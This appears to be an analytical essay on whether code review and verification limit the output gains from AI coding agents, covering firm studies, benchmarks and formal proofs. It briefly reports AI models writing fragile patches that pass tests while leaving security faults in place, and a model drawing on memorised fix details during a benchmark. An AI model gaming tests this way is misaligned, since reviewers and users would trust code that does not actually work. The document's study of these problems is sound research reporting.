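Coordination problems would produce a similar pattern. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer's advice to managers includes using smaller teams, which have fewer communication problems, and using AI to summarise meetings and cut the red tape around approvals. Those are odd remedies if the main problem is that nobody can tell whether the code is right. Arcolano (2025), in *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*, found that the way companies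 divide their code into repositories helps explain why some teams gain much more from AI than others. Arcolano is head of research at Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so has an interest in the subject.

In open-source projects, review and coordination seem to grow together. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) finds that after GitHub Copilot arrived, core contributors reviewed more pull requests and looked after a wider range of repositories. This added work led each of them to make about 164 fewer commits a year. It probably included both reading unfamiliar code and coordinating more projects and contributors.

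Part of the gap may not be a loss, because a release can contain two new features or twenty. Demirer and colleagues counted how many of a developer's recent projects had a release in a given week, so the size of a release didn't affect the count. A project that releases once a month will have 12 releases a year, however much code the agents write. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that AI-assisted pull requests are 18% larger. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether AI leads developers to split the same work into more commits, and found that lines per commit didn't fall. If commits, pull requests and releases all hold more than they used to, counting them understates how much software has grown. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and agents are known to write verbose code.

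The study also covers tools that people adopted by the end of 2025, and its data on their work end in March 2026. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after a new model came out in November 2025, and the data don't include the surge in agent-drafted pull requests between March and September 2026. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if tools take over more of the later layers. Their data on private work are also limited. In a check against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, public traces identified only 24% of the people using autonomous agents, although most of those people's agent use was public.

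To tell whether checking is the constraint, researchers would need to see where work waits. If it is, finished pull requests should pile up awaiting review while the people who prepare releases have time to spare. If the constraint is deciding what to build, reviewers should have short queues and agents should sit idle. Public counts of commits and releases can't show either pattern. Companies' internal records can come closer, including the Jellyfish records that Chen and Stratton use to follow individual tasks inside firms.

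## What happened to code review as output rose

Two studies of internal records, one at a single company and the other across several hundred, found that pull requests were straining reviewers. At the single company, reviewers commented on a shrinking share of changes, and a growing share had no human reviewer. Across the larger group, however, review became slower and reviewers wrote more comments.

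### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company e-mailed its engineers a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tracked the results in company records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. It gave its developers AI coding tools with no cap on use, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

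Output doubled, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this method, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and continued use brought the total gain to about 46%. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, when new models, AI reviewers and pressure to meet the target overlapped, so the comparison can't show how much of it AI caused.

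Reviewers faced more pull requests, and longer ones. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Dividing the total growth in pull requests by the growth per developer suggests that the number of active developers also grew by a factor of about 1.5. The company seems to have gained reviewers by adding developers, without a larger share of them reviewing code.

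The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with substantive review, meaning at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, a category's count can rise even as its share falls. The counts in this table are estimates, made by applying the shares that He and colleagues report to 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it. Human reviews that weren't substantive are counted as silent approvals.

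| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Count before | Count after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent human approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| AI review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

On these estimates, people did roughly two-thirds more substantive reviews than before, while the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of merged pull requests that received a substantive review had peaked at about 48% before the target was announced. Measured from that peak, the number of substantive reviews rose by only about a third.

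With 1.5 times as many reviewers sharing the work, the estimates imply about 11% more substantive reviews per person and nearly twice as many silent approvals. Direct counts by He and colleagues were similar. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

If a careful review takes an hour, as in the refund example, three a month took the typical reviewer well under an hour a week. A few people reviewed far more than that and may have had no time to spare, but the typical reviewer could probably have commented on more changes if the company had made it a priority. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so writing a comment didn't count toward it. Careful review was therefore limited partly by what the company rewarded.

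As AI reviewers spread, a person may approve a change without comment because the AI has already raised the point they would have made, so a silent approval isn't always careless.

### Shorter queues, but not faster reviews

The company's delays at first looked like a temporary bottleneck. He and his colleagues measured the time from a developer's first commit to the merge, and found that the 90th percentile rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026.

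For pull requests that received a substantive review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slower process. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval, much as Meta does with certain low-risk diffs.

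AI-written changes took longer to review even when they were no bigger. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests that a company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from rework. However, developers may use AI for different kinds of tasks, which the comparison can't fully account for.

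The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. One would expect more reverts if thinner review had let many more defects through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

The stable revert rate is reassuring about the average change, but less so about the product. With three times as many pull requests, it still means nearly three times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the rate. A fault also leads to a revert only if somebody notices it. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

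The share of pull requests that merged also fell, from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15% of a much larger total, so the number of unmerged pull requests grew about fivefold. Some were probably rejected and others abandoned by their authors. Both kinds account for part of the gap between how much code was written and how much shipped.

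### Slower, fuller review at hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives a broader picture, using Jellyfish's records of its customers' coding, task tracking and calendars. It compares firms before and after they adopted AI tools, with firms that adopted later or not at all as a control group. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton, both Harvard economists, defend this assumption by pointing out that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which probably has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

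In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms up to March 2026, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks didn't clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The average task didn't seem to get bigger either, so larger tasks don't appear to be hiding a gain. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review was holding back output.

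A November update to the paper uses data up to August 2026, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Almost all the new results are larger than the earlier ones, and Woodruff (2026) summarises them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
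| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

The longer wait for a reviewer is the most direct sign of a bottleneck, because a finished change sits untouched during that time. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of the backlog. The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. With 35.7% more pull requests staying 56.1% longer, the average number awaiting approval would be about 2.1 times what it was. Demirer and colleagues couldn't look for this backlog in their data.

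It is less clear that reviewers were reading each change more closely. If review labour rose 43.4% and pull requests rose 35.7%, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. The calendar time spent in active review rose by much more, probably because reviewers and authors were going back and forth and waiting for each other's replies. People also wrote more comments per change, which is better evidence of fuller review.

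With the average changes in the labour figures, a developer who spent 30 hours a week writing code and five reviewing it would spend about 23 hours writing and seven reviewing, which leaves five hours free. A firm saves time overall unless it already spent more than half as much time on review as on coding. This leaves the question of why the review queue grew if people had hours to spare.

One possible answer is that the developers with spare hours didn't know the code that needed review. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of reviews in the study came from someone who already knew the code. A developer who has never seen the refund code can't say much about it. Woodruff infers that a firm can't solve this just by hiring, because the capacity to review each part of a system depends on how many people understand that part.

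This figure only partly supports the premise that the supply of good checkers grows slowly. Companies often send a change to whoever maintains that code, so the figure partly reflects habit and doesn't show how badly a newcomer would do. It also suggests that the shortage may be of people who know one company's system, rather than people with a general talent for checking. A new colleague could learn the system by working on it for a while, but couldn't take much of that knowledge to another employer.

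Woodruff had argued in an essay that same week that reviewers under pressure usually approve code without scrutinizing it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now sees review as a safeguard that is working under heavy load, and attributes the gap between pull requests and finished tasks to reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. The extra revisions fit that explanation, but a growing backlog would also delay finished tasks, even if every change in it were sound.

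This study's evidence on defects is as thin as the evidence from the single company. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, but Woodruff points out that bug reports are very different from a count of outages and that the paper has no incident data. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code, which adds work for the people with the least spare time.

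### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Chen and Stratton measured the average number of comments per pull request, while He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests with at least one human comment. Suppose four of ten pull requests get comments, with two comments each. Later, only two of ten get comments, but with six each. The average has risen by half, while the share with a comment has halved.

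Something like this may have happened at the single company. In regressions by He and colleagues, the average number of human comments per pull request was at least 40% higher after the target was announced, even though the share with a substantive review was falling. That increase is close to the 38.6% across the Jellyfish firms, though the comparison is imprecise because the count may include replies from a pull request's own author to a reviewer or a bot. It still suggests that people at this company concentrated their attention on fewer changes.

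The studies also agree that the changes people did review moved more slowly. They still differ on how many changes skipped human review, and the company's policies matter to that difference. It had set a numerical target for merges, and after June 2025 an automated reviewer looked at 82% of its pull requests. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the Jellyfish firms had also adopted AI review tools, but people there still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

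The surges also differed in size. A team that receives a third more pull requests can let them wait a little longer, but with three times as many, the queue would keep growing until somebody added reviewers, turned work away or relaxed the review standards. If that is right, the Jellyfish firms may come to resemble the single company as their agents write more code, though neither study tests this.

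The period covered probably explains less, since the Jellyfish data run four months later yet show fuller review. Dates do seem to matter within the Jellyfish data, though. A Jellyfish blog post about a preliminary version of the paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, reported that pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster and that code quality wasn't suffering. The post treats 2025 as the year of getting the tools adopted. Chen and Stratton later found a slowdown specific to agents.

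Finally, neither sample is typical. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. Woodruff suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. An average over 655 firms can also hide some that behaved exactly like that one company.

### Two paths to 2031

Chen and Stratton also use a model of software production to simulate the next five years. Woodruff reports that, in the simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4% by 2031, to about 2.8 times the level in the slower case.

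The levelling-off is expected when code and review are complements. The simulation assumes this relationship, so it shows how much is at stake if the model is right but isn't evidence that it is. The faster path may also be too optimistic. If deciding what to build takes as much of the week as Demirbas thinks, that work would limit output well before review stopped doing so.

Woodruff worries about what executives will do with the larger number. A company can make review faster with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change quickly. It can also make review look faster by approving more changes automatically or setting a target for the time to merge. Both approaches lower the time to approval shown on a dashboard. The single company shows how this can happen, because its overall delays fell in 2026 while its careful reviews remained slower than before the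 surge.

### Where the 91% comes from

Articles on the subject often repeat that AI has raised review time by 91%. Code Board's *The Review Bottleneck*, for example, cites this figure and reports that developers using AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, without limiting any of the three figures to a particular group of companies.

All three figures come from *The AI Productivity Paradox*, a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The report uses telemetry from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams, and the figures describe teams with high AI adoption. They are correlations, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways, including how they review code. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if a given team adopted AI.

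The 91% figure measures elapsed time, not the hours people spent reviewing. It comes from records of when pull requests move from one stage to the next, so it includes nights, meetings and lunch. Chen and Stratton's 56.1% figure also measures elapsed time, but it is the better number to quote for the effect of agents because it comes from a before-and-after comparison with other firms as a control.

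Managers report the same pattern, though some work for companies that sell AI. Josh King, chief technology officer of the enterprise AI firm &above, told LeadDev that a project there used to have three or four pull requests open at once and now has more than 20, and that review takes up about half of a developer's job. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

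The same article describes data on 28 million customer workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity was intense on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare a change, but flat or falling on the main branch. A review bottleneck would produce this pattern, but so would developers using agents to try more ideas and throwing most of them away.

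### The burden on open-source maintainers

Anyone can send an open-source project a pull request, but the project can't tell its volunteers to spend more time on review. The best evidence on how AI changes the balance between contributors and maintainers comes from the period when AI coding tools worked as autocomplete. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, a study from Tilburg University, uses the June 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which officially supported only some programming languages. It compares Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects written in others.

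Occasional contributors with the shortest track records made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Their submissions needed 2.4% more revisions before they were accepted. The core contributors, who know each project best, reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits.

The direction of the study's results fits the common reading that review crowded out core contributors' own work, but a 6.5% increase in review looks too small to account for a 19% fall in their commits, unless they already spent most of their time on review or each review became much more demanding. Some of the fall may also reflect managers reassigning people, since Microsoft owns the projects and may have employed many of these contributors.

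Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. Code from accounts that run fleets of agents received far fewer comments per line still. In this respect the projects resemble the single company more than the Jellyfish firms. The November figures imply that the average pull request at those firms grew by about 6% while its comments grew by 38.6%, so comments per line rose by roughly 30%.

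Comments per line can fall for harmless reasons. Agents write verbose code, and an AI reviewer may have dealt with the small points first. Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned with whether anyone understands the result, and argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They propose that AI laboratories let independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defense. If nobody could, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. Such an audit would measure understanding, which a record of clicks and comments can't, but it would also take time from people who are already short of it.

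Many agents' changes are merged with no second person involved. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, but with an average of only 38 pull requests per agent, the ranking may be largely chance. The lack of a reviewer also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The person who gave the agent its task may have read every line before merging, and a maintainer who works alone has no colleague to ask.

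AI reviewers have spread through public code as well as inside companies. Osmani quotes GitHub figures showing that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. The figures don't show how many defects the agents found or how much time they saved maintainers.

Some projects now limit the code that reaches reviewers. SQLite refuses agentic code, and Pi automatically closes pull requests from strangers. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had the same trouble with reports of security holes. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* recounts that they stopped paying rewards for genuine reports in January 2026, after AI-generated ones had taken up reviewers' attention without revealing anything they could act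 on. A person using AI could produce a plausible report in minutes and lost nothing if it was wrong, while a maintainer had to investigate each one to find out.

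## Checking code against a specification

People read slowly, so a machine could relieve reviewers by comparing the code with its specification. How well this works depends on whether the specification is written as prose, tests or formal logic. A function that sorts a list shows which errors each form catches and which it misses.

### Three ways to specify a sort

A prose specification might be "Return the list in ascending order." A reviewer will probably notice if a function sorts backwards, but also has to decide what the sentence leaves open. If the items are order numbers stored as text, a computer will normally put "10" before "9", because it compares the first characters. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the list is for. The check takes a skilled person's time, and somebody has to repeat it whenever the code changes.

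A test takes much less effort to repeat, because a programmer or an agent writes it once and a computer reruns it after every change. A test of a sorting function might give it [3, 1, 2] and confirm that it returns [1, 2, 3]. However, a function that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] would also pass. A test is a partial specification, because it fixes the right answer for one input and leaves all the others open.

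A formal specification covers every input with a general rule. A natural first attempt is that the output is in order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j,

where out[i] is the item at position i of the output. A function that returns an empty list meets this rule, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. To exclude it, the specification needs a second rule, that the output contains the same items as the input. "The same items" has to mean the same number of each:

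count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v.

If the specification didn't require each value to appear equally often in the input and output, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], since both lists contain only ones and twos. Given a list of a shop's sales, that function would keep only one sale of each amount.

| What the function does | Passes the test | Output in order | Same items, same counts |
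|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | no | yes | no |
| Always returns [1, 2, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| Sorts, but drops duplicates | yes | yes | no |
| Returns the list unchanged | no | no | yes |
| Tries every order until one is right | yes | yes | yes |
| Sorts quickly | yes | yes | yes |

For plain numbers, the two rules together allow only one output for each input, but they don't limit how long the function takes to produce it. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so a function that sorted them by trying a billion orders a second could take 77 years. The rules also don't restrict what else the function does, so they would allow one that sorts the list correctly and e-mails a copy to a stranger.

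The specification also doesn't fix the order of equal items. Suppose a clerk has sorted the shop's orders by date and now sorts them by price. Either of two £40 orders can come first, though the clerk would probably like the older one to stay first. Programmers call a sort that keeps equal items in their earlier order "stable", and whoever writes the specification can add a third rule that requires this. They can also limit the number of comparisons, which excludes the 77-year version, but they have to think of each rule.

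A computer can also test code against the rules without a proof, by running it on thousands of random lists and checking each output. This finds most mistakes quickly, but not those that only unusual lists trigger. In 2015, a team led by Stijn de Gouw tried to prove that Java's standard sorting function was correct, but failed because the function crashed on certain very long lists. Years of testing and heavy use had not revealed the defect.

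### How far passing tests falls short

Few programs have a specification as neat as the one for sorting, so most teams rely on tests. The best evidence on how well tests substitute for a full specification comes from benchmarks of coding agents. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and its change is accepted if it passes hidden tests from the project's own fix.

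OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

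The 59.4% figure overstates how flawed the whole benchmark is, because the audit concentrated on problems that a strong model found hard. The audit found flaws in 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still a lot for a set that people had already screened. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Getting good tests evidently takes a lot of skilled labour, and even that doesn't guarantee them.

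OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the release notes for the version that contained the fix. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated, after a similar audit, that about 30% of the successor's 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass, a flaw that should worry a company that relies on tests to approve code. Human engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

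Even when the tests are sound, the people who maintain a project may not want code that passes them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed.

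METR adjusted the scores because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. It treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews. Some rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

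The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is therefore better evidence that maintainers' standards differ from what tests check than of how often maintainers would reject code from today's agents.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, is meant to test whether a maintainer would merge the changes that newer models write (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). In version 1.1, a change has to satisfy hidden tests and a list of criteria that maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). The maintainers still do part of the checking, but in advance, by writing down what they would otherwise judge when they saw the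 code.

According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model at the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new version, the highest in its comparison. Because the benchmark changed, the difference between the two scores doesn't measure five months of progress. Even with the best-scoring model, a maintainer would still have to send back a lot of the code.

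Security fixes show why the difference matters. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without breaking something. They often added a fragile guard that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place, like a special case for [3, 1, 2] in a sorting function. Six vulnerabilities are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but a specification made only of examples allows this kind of failure.

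### How a proof checker works

A proof covers every input, not only the chosen examples. Suppose the sorting function works by insertion. It sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts that item before the first one that is at least as large. To prove that the output is always in order, it is enough to show that an empty list is in order and that inserting an item this way keeps an ordered list in order. A list of one item then comes out right because the function inserts that item into an empty list, a list of two because it inserts an item into a sorted list of one, and so on for every length. The rule about counts follows in the same way, since each insertion adds exactly one item.

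Programmers write such proofs in languages like Lean and Rocq, which break them into very small steps. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. For example, one rule allows "B" to be concluded from "A" and "if A then B". This checking requires no search or insight. If somebody submitted a proof for the function that returns an empty list, the steps about order would pass. But no permitted step leads to the false claim that an empty list contains as many threes as [3, 1, 2] does, so the checker would reject the proof.

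Finding the steps of a proof can be very hard, because there are many possible next steps at each point and most lead nowhere. The checker follows only the steps that worked, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the finished proof, however many attempts failed. The prime number certificates that Cook describes take little computation to check for the same reason.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. The theorem fits on one line: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and other mathematicians spent months checking it. Anthropic reports that Claude used six billion tokens, or fragments of text, to translate the proof into Lean, which then checked it mechanically. The only thing left to check separately was whether the theorem stated in the Lean file was Fermat's.

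That makes proofs unusually safe to get from an unreliable author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Checkers can still have bugs, so cautious users run more than one. Lean (2026) notes that a disagreement between independently written checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

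### From person-years to agents

Until recently, finding proofs took so much work that almost no commercial software had them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites two of the best-known successes. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, while CompCert, a compiler for the language C, took about three person-years.

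AI systems began to change this in 2025. In a JetBrains study published that March, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had promising results in Dafny, Nagini and Verus, three languages that combine code with proofs (cited in Willison's *Prediction*, 2025). Later that year, Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

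The tasks in these benchmarks were small, and somebody else had already written the specification. More of the evidence from 2026 comes from real projects. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of parallel work.

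*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, had Claude prove the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about VEIL, and it uncovered a real bug. People still had to audit the definitions, and they found most of the problems only after building a tool to make auditing easier. One mistake had weakened a theorem, so a correct proof of it would have shown less than the paper claimed. Claude had also proved the stronger version, but the checker would have accepted either.

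### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means running programs on enormous numbers of odd or damaged inputs. Each library in the project has small test programs that pass an input to the library's code. Claude turned these tests into theorems. Proving such a theorem covers every input up to a set size, whereas fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries.

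According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 of these test programs and show that, on any input under 64 megabytes, each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if it is false.

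The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing cannot test them all. For some libraries, the theorem was false at first because the code contained bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Claude had to fix them before it could finish the proofs.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length at 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Either would be too long for anyone to read, but people don't need to read it because a computer checks it.

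The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything a detailed specification requires, whereas the theorems about the libraries only exclude crashes and similar failures. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would satisfy these theorems, since it never crashes. Because of this difference, it would be misleading to multiply seL4's 20 person-years by 123 and claim a saving of more than 2,000 person-years.

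The assertions can make such a theorem stronger. If the test program sorted a list and then asserted both rules from the sorting example, proving that no assertion fails would also prove that the function sorts correctly. The strength of the 239 theorems therefore depends partly on what programmers had asserted years before. The theorems also don't cover any code that the test programs, about two per library, never reach.

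The work left to people is deciding what to prove and describing the machine the program runs on. The theorems cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the model is wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a false conclusion about the real program. The fifteen people who vouched for these choices were hardly a typical software team. They included Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross, who had both worked on formal verification for years.

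### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about software depends on a trusted base, the things people must accept without proof. A proof about the sorting function's source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the processor works as its manual describes. It doesn't cover a faulty memory chip that changes a 3 into a 7 partway through the sort.

Proving facts about the compiled program shrinks the trusted base, because a compiler bug then shows up in the code being checked. Anthropic and Theorem did this for RISC-V, but most servers and personal computers use other processors, many of them x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V. As Keles points out, people still have to trust the descriptions of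 the processor and of Linux, which are large.

Bugs tend to survive just outside the part of a program that has been proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million fuzzing runs on a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that came with a proof in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they exposed two bugs around it. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and the other was in a parser that nobody had verified.

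A proof can also be about a simplified model of the software. Category Labs, which has been verifying parts of its blockchain, Monad, since early 2025, warns that a proof about a design can miss faults when the code departs from it. For one feature, its engineers proved properties of the C++ code directly and found undefined behaviour, meaning code whose effect the language doesn't define. An ordinary review by Claude had missed it.

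Announcements tend to leave out such limits. In October 2025, Succinct announced a joint project to verify all the core components of its virtual processor, SP1 Hypercube. Gunton later examined the result and concluded that it established strong security properties for certain parts. It also had known limitations, and further gaps had come to light only recently. Keles would like people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties and assumptions each time.

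### Whether cheap proof ends the shortage of checkers

Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If every important requirement could be stated as a theorem, a reviewer would only have to read the theorems. People would then not need to read most of the code in the review queues that Chen and Stratton measured, and the premise that people must do much of the checking would be false for ordinary software.

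For some software, programmers can state precisely what it means to sort a list, to stay within a block of memory, or to keep one customer from reading another's orders. They can also state that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. Such statements are far shorter than the code, and a person who understands them can ignore how the code works. For a compression library, one rule is that decompressing a compressed file should return the original. Whoever writes that rule still has to be careful, because a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it.

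Other requirements have no such statement. Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose job is simple enough for an engineer to define, while a user interface is like the seat, which depends on guidelines, taste and what the driver wants. Some facts about the seat are provable, but no formula defines a good seat. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes for their style, and a proof of correct behaviour wouldn't have prevented those rejections.

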